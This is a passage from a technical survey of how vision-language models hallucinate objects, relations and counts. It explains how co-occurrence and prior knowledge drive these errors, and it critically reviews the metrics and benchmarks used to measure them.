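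Many hallucinated objects fall outside CHAIR's 80 categories. In *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 20 MSCOCO images and compared CHAIR with a version that uses GPT-4 to extract and match objects. After a deduction for false alarms, CHAIR caught 6% of the objects that GPT-4V hallucinated, and the GPT-4 version caught 82%. These percentages are rough because 20 images contain few errors, but a check limited to 80 categories could miss most hallucinations in detailed captions.

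A dataset's labels don't show whether objects outside its labeled categories are in an image, so this has to be checked another way. Datta and Sundararaman use a group of other vision-language models, but those models may share the bias being tested and confirm objects that aren't there.

### The hit ratio

Li and colleagues compare errors with training counts through a hit ratio, the share of hallucinated objects that belong to a list of k common ones. There are two versions:

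HR_A@k = (1/n) Σᵢ Hit@k(i) / Hallucinated(i)

HR_C@k(o) = (1/m) Σᵢ Hit@k(i, o) / Hallucinated(i)

Hallucinated(i) is the number of hallucinated objects in image i. In HR_A, Hit@k(i) is the number of these that are among the k most frequent objects in the dataset, and n is the number of images. In HR_C, Hit@k(i, o) is the number of hallucinated objects that are among the k objects that most often appear with o, and the average is over the m images that contain o. Images without a hallucination have to be excluded because their ratio would be 0/0.

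Fork is the object that co-occurs most often with plate in the matrix, so when k = 1 and o = plate, only hallucinated forks count toward the ratio's numerator. If a model hallucinates a fork in one photograph of a plate, and a fork and a cat in another, the ratios are 1/1 and 1/2, and HR_C@1(plate) is their mean, 0.75. Pooling the three errors would give 2/3. The results differ because averaging over images gives each error less weight when its caption contains more errors.

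The table shows the results for k = 10.

| Model (2023) | Ten most frequent objects, all images | Ten companions of a dining table | Ten companions of a chair | Ten companions of a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 66% | 59% | 76% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 56% | 52% | 69% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 56% | 57% | 64% |

About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one (54% to 72% when the errors are pooled). If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 79 categories, ten objects would have accounted for only about 13% of them.

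### What to compare the hit ratio with

Comparing errors with an even spread across objects is too easy a test of co-occurrence bias, because errors would also be uneven if a model favoured common objects whatever else was in the picture. Suppose two models each hallucinate one object in photographs that show only a laptop. The first chooses objects in proportion to their overall frequency, and the second in proportion to how often they appear with laptops.

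| Hallucinated object | Chosen by overall frequency | Chosen by co-occurrence with laptops |
|---|---|---|
| plate | 50% | 40% |
| fork | 44% | 30% |
| cat | 6% | 30% |

By raw count, the object that appears most often with a laptop is a plate. HR_C@1(laptop) is therefore 50% for the model whose errors don't depend on the laptop and 40% for the model whose errors do. Only the results for cats show which model has the co-occurrence bias.

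Frequent objects also make up more of a model's correct mentions, because they are present more often. A natural baseline is the share of the same k objects among all the model's mentions, or among its correct ones. If ten objects make up 60% of the correct mentions in dining-table images, a 60% share of the errors is unremarkable. Li and colleagues do not report this baseline, but their figures allow a rough comparison between an object's companions and the generally frequent objects. The companions of a dining table account for at least 10 percentage points more of the errors, and the companions of a car for around 20 points more. However, Li and colleagues scored the general list on all images and each companion list only on images with that object. Scoring both lists on the same images would be fairer.

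The baseline of correct mentions can also hide a real bias. Forks often do lie beside plates in the test images, so they take up a large share of correct mentions there too, and a model that hallucinates them because of the plates may not exceed the baseline. It is safer to compute an error rate for one object in two kinds of picture:

r(fork | plate) = photographs with a plate and no fork where the model mentions a fork / all photographs with a plate and no fork

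r(fork | no plate) = photographs with neither where the model mentions a fork / all photographs with neither

Suppose the test photographs have the same mix as the matrix, so 80 show a plate without a fork and 570 show neither. If the model hallucinates a fork in 20 of the 80 and 57 of the 570, the rates are 25% and 10%, and the error is two and a half times as common when a plate is present. Comparing shares of the errors would suggest the opposite, because 57 of the 77 hallucinated forks are in photographs without a plate. Both rates are for forks, so how common forks are overall cannot explain the difference. Photographs with plates may still differ in other ways, such as containing more spoons that look like forks.

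Some of the most striking published figures lack any such comparison. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 98% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated co-occur with correct ones. If this means that the two appeared together at least once, it is weak evidence, since every pair in the small matrix above does too. The paper also reports that 25.9% of the hallucinated objects were the top companion of a correct object and 67.9% were among the top five. These figures are more informative, but a caption with five correct objects has up to 25 different top-five companions, and a hallucinated object needs to match only one.

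Datta and Sundararaman found that 20% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's were the top companion of at least one object mentioned earlier in the caption. They conclude that the model's own words can prompt later errors. This is plausible, but most objects in a caption are also in the image, so the figures don't separate the influence of the text from that of the image. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence that the text has an influence. In captions for 500 MSCOCO images, hallucinations occurred more often in and around words that depend little on the image, and they often involved objects that commonly appear together.

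A few studies separate association from frequency. POPE's popular setting does so roughly, and Qu and Xie do so most directly, by using pointwise mutual information, which correlated with CLIP's accuracy at r = 0.97. But they measured how well CLIP recognised objects that were present, so their result is not a hallucination rate. Frequency clearly has an effect of its own. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) found that, in models that describe three-dimensional scenes, the hallucination rate for each object closely followed the share of dataset scenes that contained it.

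### Scoring whole captions: CoScore

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, compare captions that contain a hallucination with captions that do not, which seems to provide the missing baseline. Their co-occurrence score for a caption s is

CoScore_s = Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} |S(oᵢ) ∩ S(oⱼ)| / (|S(oᵢ)| + |S(oⱼ)|),

where i runs over the hallucinated objects, j runs over all the objects in the caption, and S(o) is the set of descriptions that mention o. Each pair contributes between 0, if the objects never appear together, and 0.5, if they always do.

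Suppose a caption mentions a plate, a laptop and a fork, but the image contains no fork. With the counts in the matrix, the caption's score is 320/750 + 15/450 ≈ 0.46. If the caption mentioned a cat instead of the fork, and the cat was also absent from the image, the score would be 10/450 + 15/150 ≈ 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 describe 5,000 MSCOCO images and found that captions with hallucinations tended to have higher co-occurrence scores. They show the two distributions but give no averages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

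The printed formula can't produce that comparison, because it sums only over hallucinated objects and so would give every correct caption a score of 0. They must have computed something else, because they report that between 11% and 30% of captions with above-average scores contained hallucinations for six models, and the printed formula would make that share 100%. Perhaps they summed over all objects in a correct caption. Longer captions would then score higher because they contain more pairs, and longer captions also contain more errors. It is also unclear whether S(o) comes from training captions or from MiniGPT-4's own descriptions. If it comes from the descriptions, every hallucinated fork beside a plate raises the co-occurrence count that is supposed to explain it.

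It is unclear whether the 11% to 30% is a share of captions or of objects, because the formula counts captions but the accompanying text describes a share of objects. If it counts captions, high-scoring captions seem to contain hallucinations less often than usual, since 27% to 71% of the same models' captions contained one on a different set of MSCOCO images. If it counts objects, the comparable figure is CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, which is 7% to 17%. On that reading, high scores go with more hallucination in four of the six models.

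Zhou and colleagues also give a theorem that training on fewer co-occurring pairs reduces error. In their simplified model, the score for a second object adds the evidence for the first, much as a plate might count towards a fork. Writing A for the strength of the two objects' signals, c for the ratio of feature dimensions to training samples, ρ for the fraction of samples with both objects, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, their expression for the error simplifies to

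Err = Φ(−A / √(A + 2c/ρ)).

A larger ρ makes the error smaller, the opposite of what the theorem claims. The derivation also assumes that the two objects are either both present or both absent at test time, so it doesn't cover images with a plate but no fork.

### Relations between objects

The same counting works for what objects do. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, extracted triplets of subject, relation and object from MSCOCO captions and built matrices of conditional probabilities for three kinds of pair:

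- **Subject and relation.** A chef is usually cooking, so a model may assume that any chef is.
- **Relation and object.** People usually ride bikes, so a model may miss that someone is walking beside one.
- **Relation and relation.** A man who swings a bat often also stands in dirt.

For one example of each kind (a bus, a bike and a man swinging a bat), Wu and colleagues plotted the probability that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated each of several relations. The more common combinations were more likely to produce an error. Because they plotted a probability for each relation instead of its share of all errors, a relation does not rank high merely because it comes up often. However, "riding" may still be a more common answer than "walking" in general, and the plots cover only three examples from one model.

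One test image shows a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball. LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a soccer player was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when asked about a cat. The image was the same both times, so the error seems to come from the association between the words "soccer player" and kicking a ball. This is only one example, but it suggests what to look for in a controlled test.

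All four models that Wu and colleagues tested were less accurate on relations than on objects. On yes-or-no questions about the same collection of images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 78% for objects and 71% for relations, and Qwen-VL's was 87% and 79%. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the scarcity of relations in training data. MSCOCO captions average 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words, and 97,522 of the 591,753 contain no relation word. Relations may also be harder to see, since judging whether someone is riding a bike requires more than finding the person and the bike.

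### Choosing test images by co-occurrence

Instead of explaining errors after the fact, one can use the matrix to pick images that should provoke them. Qiu and colleagues did this with GQA, a public dataset with detailed annotations of objects and their relations. Applied to the small matrix, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Find an object with a strong companion. The plate qualifies, since P(fork | plate) = 80%.
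2. Find the object that least often accompanies it. This is the cat, since P(cat | plate) = 2.5%.
3. Collect images that contain the plate and the cat but no fork.

To test object hallucination, they compared 50 images selected in this way with 50 random ones from the same dataset. Faithfulness is the share of mentioned objects that match the human annotations.

| Model | Faithfulness, random images | Faithfulness, selected images |
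|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.5% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4V | 64.1% | 61.6% |

LLaVA-1.5's drop of 12.4 points looks substantial, but the other two drops are small for samples of this size. The selected images also contained 1.69 more objects on average, so they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to co-occurrence. Faithfulness counts every unsupported object, so the drop doesn't show that the additional errors were absent objects that usually appear with the ones shown. Counting only those errors, on images with equal numbers of objects, would test the co-occurrence explanation more directly.

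### When the training data are not public

Outsiders can't count object pairs in the training data of most frontier models. They can still compare r(fork | plate) with r(fork | no plate), because both rates come from test images alone. They lack the co-occurrence matrix they would use to predict which pairs to test, but there are several substitutes for it.

When a model's training data is secret, the simplest approach is to use co-occurrence counts from a public dataset, as Qiu and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4V on images chosen with GQA statistics. This works to the extent that the same pairings, such as forks with plates, are common in both datasets, and it will miss associations found only in the secret data. A weak result, like GPT-4V's drop of 2.5 points, could mean that the model has little bias or that the public counts are a poor guide to its bias.

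Datta and Sundararaman replace counts with word embeddings, which are vectors that place words with related uses close together. For each hallucinated object h, they find the greatest cosine similarity

max_o cos(E(h), E(o)),

where E is the embedding and o runs over the objects in the image and those already in the caption. They also compute it over the most frequent objects in a reference dataset (they used MSCOCO), and the ratio of the two gives some control for frequency. The weakness is that a fork is close to a spoon as well as to a plate, so the score mixes similarity errors with co-occurrence errors.

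Researchers can also ask a language model which objects usually appear together. To create training examples for their caption reviser, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list three objects likely to appear with those in a caption. They did this partly to avoid the biases of any one dataset. This method provides pairs to test but not how often they occur together.

The last option is to ask the model under test, without showing it an image, how likely a fork is in a scene with a plate. If its answers predict where it hallucinates, the errors follow its language prior, although this test misses any associations that exist only in the image encoder. These substitutes can help predict where a closed model will err, but they can't identify which of its training data to change.

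## Testing the cause by changing or removing the image

A model that hallucinates forks more often in photographs with plates may be responding to something else in them, such as napkins or a close-up view of a table. Neither the hit ratio nor a comparison of r(fork | plate) with r(fork | no plate) can separate these possibilities, but an intervention can. A researcher takes a photograph with a plate and no fork, for which the model wrongly answers "yes" when asked if there is a fork, then replaces only the plate and asks again. If the false "yes" goes away, the plate was part of its cause.

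This test identifies what the model responds to in the picture, but not which training data the association came from.

### Cues in unedited photographs

The simple comparison is still a good way to find out which objects are worth replacing. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated it. For a target object such as a bird, their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and background elements that often appear with birds. Filters remove any that are part of a bird or hard to detect.
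2. An object detector looks for each of these cues in a large set of photographs without birds, and ranks the photographs by its confidence that the cue is there.
3. The model under test answers three versions of the question "Is there a bird?" for the 50 or 100 photographs at the top of each ranking, and for as many at the bottom.
4. The cue with the largest difference in false "yes" answers counts as the strongest cue for birds.

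A feeder was LLaVA's strongest cue for a bird. The table shows how often each model falsely answered "yes", averaged over the target objects in MSCOCO and in 100 categories of ImageNet, another large set of labelled photographs.

| Model | MSCOCO, with cue | MSCOCO, without | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
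| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates its size somewhat, although a comparison with a random baseline suggests that chance does not explain the result. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare models. The cues also help models recognise objects that are there. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88% of objects present in MSCOCO images when the strongest cue accompanied them and 68% when it didn't.

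The researchers came closer to an intervention by deleting the target object from photographs that contained it. They dropped the image patches that covered the object before the encoder processed them. On MSCOCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object 35% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 15% of the time when that cue was absent, compared with 5.5% for a black picture. The difference between 35% and 15% suggests that the surroundings contribute to these false reports. The percentages are harder to interpret individually, because the missing patches can leave a hole in the shape of the object, and models rarely if ever see pictures with holes during training.

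Part of this dependence arises in the image encoder, before the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder's vectors alone, and recognition fell by about 6 points without the cue, similar to the drop for the whole Qwen2-VL model. This fits what Qu and Xie found for CLIP.

### Replacing one object in the picture

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit the photographs. They start from a causal diagram of the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and the co-occurrence bias C. The arrows X → Y and Q → Y mean that the answer depends on the image and the question, as it should. The arrow C → X means that co-occurrence patterns influence which objects appear together in images, and C → Y means that they also influence the answer directly. This creates a back-door path, X ← C → Y, which can link image and answer even if the model doesn't use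 visual evidence of the object it is asked about. Setting the image by hand, written do(X = x_cf), removes the arrow C → X because the researcher decides which objects appear together.

The diagram uses C for both the patterns in the world that determine what is in the images and the bias in the model's weights that affects its answers. The weights are fixed at test time, so given the same pixels and question, the model computes the same probabilities whether a camera or an editing program produced the picture. Nothing therefore confounds the relationship between the image X and the answer Y as wholes. Objects within the picture are confounded with each other because people, skis and snowboards appear in the same snowy scenes, and editing is useful because it separates them.

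The edited images come from an automatic procedure, shown here for a photograph of a skier:

1. Take a labelled object in the photograph as the target (the person), and draw a second, contextual object from those that often accompany it (the skis).
2. List the objects that least often appear with skis, and have Gemini, Google's model, choose one that would fit visually in place of the person (a bear).
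3. Have Gemini describe the photograph and rewrite the description with a bear instead of a person.
4. Outline the person with a segmentation model, enlarge the outline so that its shape gives less away, and have an image generator fill the area according to the new description.
5. Discard poor results by hand.

This turned 757 MSCOCO photographs into 1,387 edited ones. Xu and colleagues then asked 9,709 questions of the form "Is there a {object} in this image?" Some are about the contextual object (skis), which should be present both before and after the edit. Others are about absent objects that often accompany the original target, such as a snowboard. For the edited pictures, there are also questions about the new object (the bear). The three measures are

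CAC = accuracy on contextual objects before the edit − accuracy after it

AAC = accuracy on absent objects after the edit − accuracy before it

CHR = 1 − accuracy on the new object.

A high CAC means the model recognised the skis less often once the person was gone. A high AAC means the model stopped reporting an absent snowboard. CHR stands for "counterfactual object hallucination rate", but it counts how often the model denies an object that is there.

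| Model | Contextual objects correct, before → after | CAC | Absent objects correct, before → after | AAC | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9 → 86.4 | 4.5 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 → 79.2 | 3.6 | 94.8 → 95.0 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 5.4 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 89.8 → 86.6 | 3.2 | 78.1 → 80.9 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
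| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 2.8 | 72.4 → 79.5 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8 → 77.9 | 3.8 | 93.7 → 94.0 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 → 68.2 | 1.8 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 3.6 | 91.0 → 92.5 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 8.1 | 87.4 → 87.7 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

AAC is the measure most directly related to hallucination, and changes in it are easier to interpret as a share of the errors. Kimi-VL falsely reported 24.8% of the absent objects before the edit and 14.6% after it, so replacing a single object removed about two fifths of its false "yes" answers. The same edit removed about a quarter of InternVL2.5's. AAC changed by half a percentage point or less for four other models, which could be chance. This doesn't rule out co-occurrence bias in those models, because the snow and skis are still in the image and could still lead a model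 to report a snowboard.

Xu and colleagues conclude that every model is susceptible to some degree and that newer ones, such as Qwen2.5-VL, may be more so. The second claim is weak. Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest CAC of the nine models and a low AAC, so the case against it depends on its CHR of 27.3%. But it also missed 30% of the contextual objects in the unedited photographs, so it seems to answer "no" often, whether the object is odd or ordinary. Only InternVL2.5, MiniCPM and Gemini denied the new objects more often than the contextual objects in unedited photographs, and only InternVL2.5 did so by a wide margin (29% against 11%). The comparison is rough, since the new objects may be larger or more central than the contextual ones.

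### When the edit itself causes the change

Editing an object in a picture also changes other parts of the picture. The enlarged outline around a skier may cover part of the skis, and the image generator may redraw them badly. CAC would then rise even for an unbiased model. The edited picture may also look unnatural and make the model more likely to answer "no" in general. This would raise both CAC and AAC, because both increase when the model answers "yes" less often after the edit.

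Xu and colleagues acknowledged the problem of visual artifacts and used CLIP to check the redrawn area. Its similarity to the new object's name rose from 20.6 to 27.5, and its similarity to the old object's name fell from 26.5 to 22.4. These scores show that the object was replaced, but not whether the skis were preserved.

A better check would be a control edit that replaces the skier with another person by the same procedure. Suppose a model recognises the skis in 90% of the original photographs, 87% of those with a different person and 82% of those with a bear. CAC would be 8 points, but 3 would come from the editing and 5 from the bear. Xu and colleagues report no such control, so their smaller differences could be side effects of the editing. A large AAC such as Kimi-VL's is harder to explain this way, although a general shift towards "no" might still account for some of it.

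A simple shift towards caution doesn't explain the caption results, because models named more absent objects in edited pictures. The published averages imply that CHAIR_S for Qwen2.5-VL was about 25% on the original photographs and 55% on the edited ones. However, the human captions that CHAIR normally accepts as evidence describe the original photograph, and the generator may have added objects that nobody listed. Some of the increase may therefore come from errors in the reference data used for scoring.

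### Changing the object in the question

Another way to avoid editing flaws is to leave the photograph unchanged and ask about a different object. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) does this to test both errors that context can cause, which are missing an unexpected object and reporting an expected one that is absent. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a computer mouse in an office but missed a train that was also there. In another, it correctly said there was no car on a baseball field but reported a ball that wasn't in the picture.

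To find incongruous objects, the researchers rank the labelled objects in each photograph by the area they cover. They give GPT-4o the names of the larger half, without the picture, and use it to classify each smaller object as expected or unexpected alongside them. The unexpected objects become questions with the answer "yes". To find expected but absent objects, the researchers look up the most similar photograph in the dataset and use CLIP to rank the candidates by how well their names match it. For one photograph, this produced questions about an oven, a microwave and a spoon. A manual check of 300 questions found mistakes in 2%.

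In a pilot with 50 questions, the researchers kept POPE's photographs but chose new objects by hand. Four models answered 96% to 100% of the POPE questions correctly, but only around 56% to 60% of the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The exact rate is unreliable because there were only 50 questions, all hand-picked, but the drop is too large to be chance.

On the full benchmark, GPT-4o recognised 80% of the incongruous objects and rejected 71% of the expected but absent ones. GLM-4V-9B, an open model, recognised only 38% and rejected 92%. GLM-4V hallucinated less because it answered "yes" only 23% of the time. It is unclear how many objects the models missed because of their surroundings. The procedure picks the incongruous objects from the smaller half of the objects in each picture, so some may just be hard to see. A fairer test would show an object of the same size where people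 expect it.

### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

Expectations about an object also include how many parts it has. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, the models' average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched the usual number. They answered correctly for 1% of the three-legged birds and 2.5% of the five-legged mammals.

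A model can score perfectly on the unaltered pictures without counting, for example by outputting "two" for a bird from memory. And since each alteration adds or removes only one item, a miscount will often match the usual number by accident. But two other results make it unlikely that poor counting explains all of the errors. Accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues masked the background and left the parts to be counted, although a blank background may also make counting easier. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", into the picture, even though the name doesn't change the stripes.

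In this study, the models also failed on flags, boards and grids drawn with code, so flaws introduced by an image generator can't explain those errors. One task used a grid invented for the test, in which every cell but one followed a pattern. Models often treated the odd cell as if it followed the pattern too. They can't have memorised that grid, so some of these errors come from regularities in the picture rather than from knowledge acquired in training.

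Newer models still make such errors. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested several on altered pictures and recorded how often a wrong answer agreed with the prior. Two of its categories cover whether something is present and how many there are.

| Model | Presence: correct | Presence: followed the prior | Counting: correct | Counting: followed the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 36.5% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
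| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.9% | 62.1% | 14.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4% | 23.1% | 13.0% | 85.8% |

GPT-5's accuracy on presence fell by almost 40 points after the alteration, from 97% on the original pictures. The larger Qwen model did far better than the smaller one on presence but no better on counting. Success on one type of altered picture is therefore weak evidence of success on another. In the benchmark's industrial category, however, GPT-5 did better on the altered pictures (85%) than on the originals (73%).

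CDH-Bench, the set of common-sense conflicts by Chen and colleagues, includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It has 300 pairs of generated pictures, divided equally between odd counts, odd relations (such as mice hunting cats) and odd attributes (such as a blue banana). People checked that each anomaly was clear and that the ordinary picture in the pair had none. The main measures are

CFAD = accuracy on ordinary pictures − accuracy on altered pictures

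CCR = wrong answers on altered pictures that match common sense / all wrong answers on altered pictures.

The benchmark asks the same yes-or-no question about both pictures in a pair. The published examples ask about the ordinary version, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", so the right answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the altered one. The drawback is that a model that tends to answer "yes" will lose accuracy on the altered pictures whatever it knows about chickens. Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no drop on these questions, may tend to answer "no", which would lower its accuracy on the ordinary pictures.

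The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem and give better evidence of a prior. GPT-5.4 was right about 95% of the ordinary pictures and 59% of the altered ones. Of its errors on the altered pictures, 73% matched common sense, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors on the altered pictures, and 58% of them matched common sense.

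GPT-5.4's wrong answers matched common sense 88% of the time for attributes and 54% for counts. Nearly half of its counting errors were therefore numbers that neither the picture nor common sense supports, which suggests poor counting as well as a strong prior. Reasoning before answering raised the open Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on altered multiple-choice questions from 46% to 60%, but 83% of its remaining errors still matched common sense, compared with 85% without reasoning.

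### Removing the image

Researchers can also remove the picture and ask the same question. The model's answer then comes from its language prior. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures they never supplied, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. On average, leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing pictures without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

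When Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly diagnosed medical images that did not exist, it reported diseases, including urgent ones such as melanoma and heart attack, far more often than normal findings. Such answers therefore don't simply reflect how common things are. The model's prior may reflect what people write about, or which images they ask about, more than what most patients have.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. On average, accuracy without images was 70% to 80% of accuracy with them, a ratio the team calls the mirage score. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10%.

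The mirage score makes no allowance for lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% without images. If it gets 50% with them, its mirage score is 50%, although it knew nothing without the pictures. With c for the accuracy of random guessing, the share of its accuracy above chance that a model keeps is

(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

The published counts allow this calculation for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks.

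| Benchmark | Options | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 5 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

About half is still a lot for tests of vision, so these benchmarks are poor measures of whether a model uses the image. The model may still use an image when it has one. A model that outputs "yellow" when asked the color of a banana without an image will also output "yellow" for a photograph of a yellow banana, and may well have used the photograph. To show whether the model relies on the photograph or on prior knowledge, the test needs a banana of an unexpected color, such as green.

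Asadi and colleagues ran part of that test by removing every question that GPT-5.1 or either of two Gemini models had answered correctly without the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 still got 67% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, so it can't have been ignoring them. On MicroVQA it got only 15%, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. This is partly due to the selection, since the model had guessed wrong without the image on every remaining question, and repeating those guesses would give a score close to zero. But the images evidently helped it much less in microscopy than in academic subjects. The researchers say they do not claim that models never use images.

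How the researcher removes the image also matters. When researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works in two modes. A simpler possibility is that the instruction makes it more cautious. Either way, a developer who tells the model that the image is missing will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

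For a single error, a stricter test compares probabilities. The prior is a plausible cause only if the model, given the question alone, rates the wrong answer as likelier than the right one:

p(wrong answer | question) > p(right answer | question).

A model that calls a green banana yellow will probably meet this condition, but one that calls it blue probably won't. Meeting it shows that the prior favoured the error, but bad lighting could still have been the deciding factor.

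A test without the image can also miss the errors in which co-occurrence bias is most obvious. For example, a plate in a photograph may cause a model to wrongly answer "yes" to "Is there a fork in the image?" The question doesn't mention a plate, so removing the photograph also removes the trigger, and the model may correctly answer "no". Detecting this type of error requires keeping the plate visible, or at least mentioning it in the text, and removing only the evidence about the fork.

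### Stored knowledge and suggestion

The wording of a question can also lead to a false answer. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) try to separate this influence from that of learned co-occurrence by asking four questions about each MSCOCO photograph. For a baseball scene, three of the questions are about a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but expected). The fourth, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", assumes that the cap is there. The expected object is the absent one with the highest total pointwise mutual information with the objects in the picture.

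The table shows each model's accuracy on the photographs whose candidate objects came from MSCOCO's labels. An answer to the loaded question is correct if it denies that the object is there.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Expected absent object | Loaded question about the expected object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
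| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The third column differs from the second only in the choice of absent object, so the drop of 11 to 37 points is evidence of co-occurrence bias under neutral wording. Some of the drop may come from wrong labels, as in POPE's adversarial setting, because the labels for absent objects came from detectors and another vision-language model.

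Khayatan and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the models' vision is good enough and that most hallucinations come from text and background knowledge. But the present objects make this test too easy. In each photograph, the researchers picked the present object most strongly associated with the expected absent one, so the bat in the baseball scene is also an expected object, and a model could use the context to help recognise it. An incongruous object, like ORIC's train, would test vision better.

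Every model makes more errors on the loaded question than on the neutral one, but the loaded question combines two influences, because the cap is both expected in the scene and assumed in the question. Separating them would also require a loaded question about the unrelated object, such as what the statue is made of. The PVFH-Bench results described earlier include such a comparison, in which loaded wording misled models even about random objects, but more often about look-alikes.

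Warning a model about misleading cues can increase its errors. When Hosseini and colleagues told three open models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, the false "yes" rate in photographs with a strong cue rose for all three, with LLaVA's going from 12.5% to 24.6%. Telling the models which cue was strongest lowered the rate slightly for Llama (from 11.0% to 10.3%) and by about half for Qwen2-VL (from 9.5% to 4.8%).

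## Testing a model outside its training domain

In the fork example, the model's error rate on the same kind of photograph rose from 43% to 92% when the model was used in a region where forks are rare. A test set that resembles the training data cannot reveal this problem, so a developer has to test the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The table lists three kinds of difference, with a test for each.

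| Gap | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects in new combinations | A laptop in a bathtub | Keep certain pairs of objects out of training, then test on images that contain them |
| New object categories | A zebra, for a model that never learned the word | Keep some categories out of training, or test on a dataset that has more of them |
| New kinds of image | A chest X-ray or a satellite image | Ask the same model the same kind of question in both domains |

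The gaps often occur together. For example, a satellite image of a harbour shows ships from an unfamiliar angle, next to things that rarely appear beside ships in ordinary photographs. Testing the gaps separately is still useful, because a model that has never learned to name an object needs different training from one that can name the object but associates it with the wrong surroundings.

### New combinations of familiar objects

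Rohrbach and colleagues tested the effect of this gap with the MSCOCO split described earlier, in which the object pairs in the test captions do not appear in the training captions. The table shows CHAIR_S, the share of captions that name an object not in the image, for all four models.

| Captioning model | Ordinary split | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Att2In | 10.8% | 14.1% |
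| TopDown | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4% | 6.2% |

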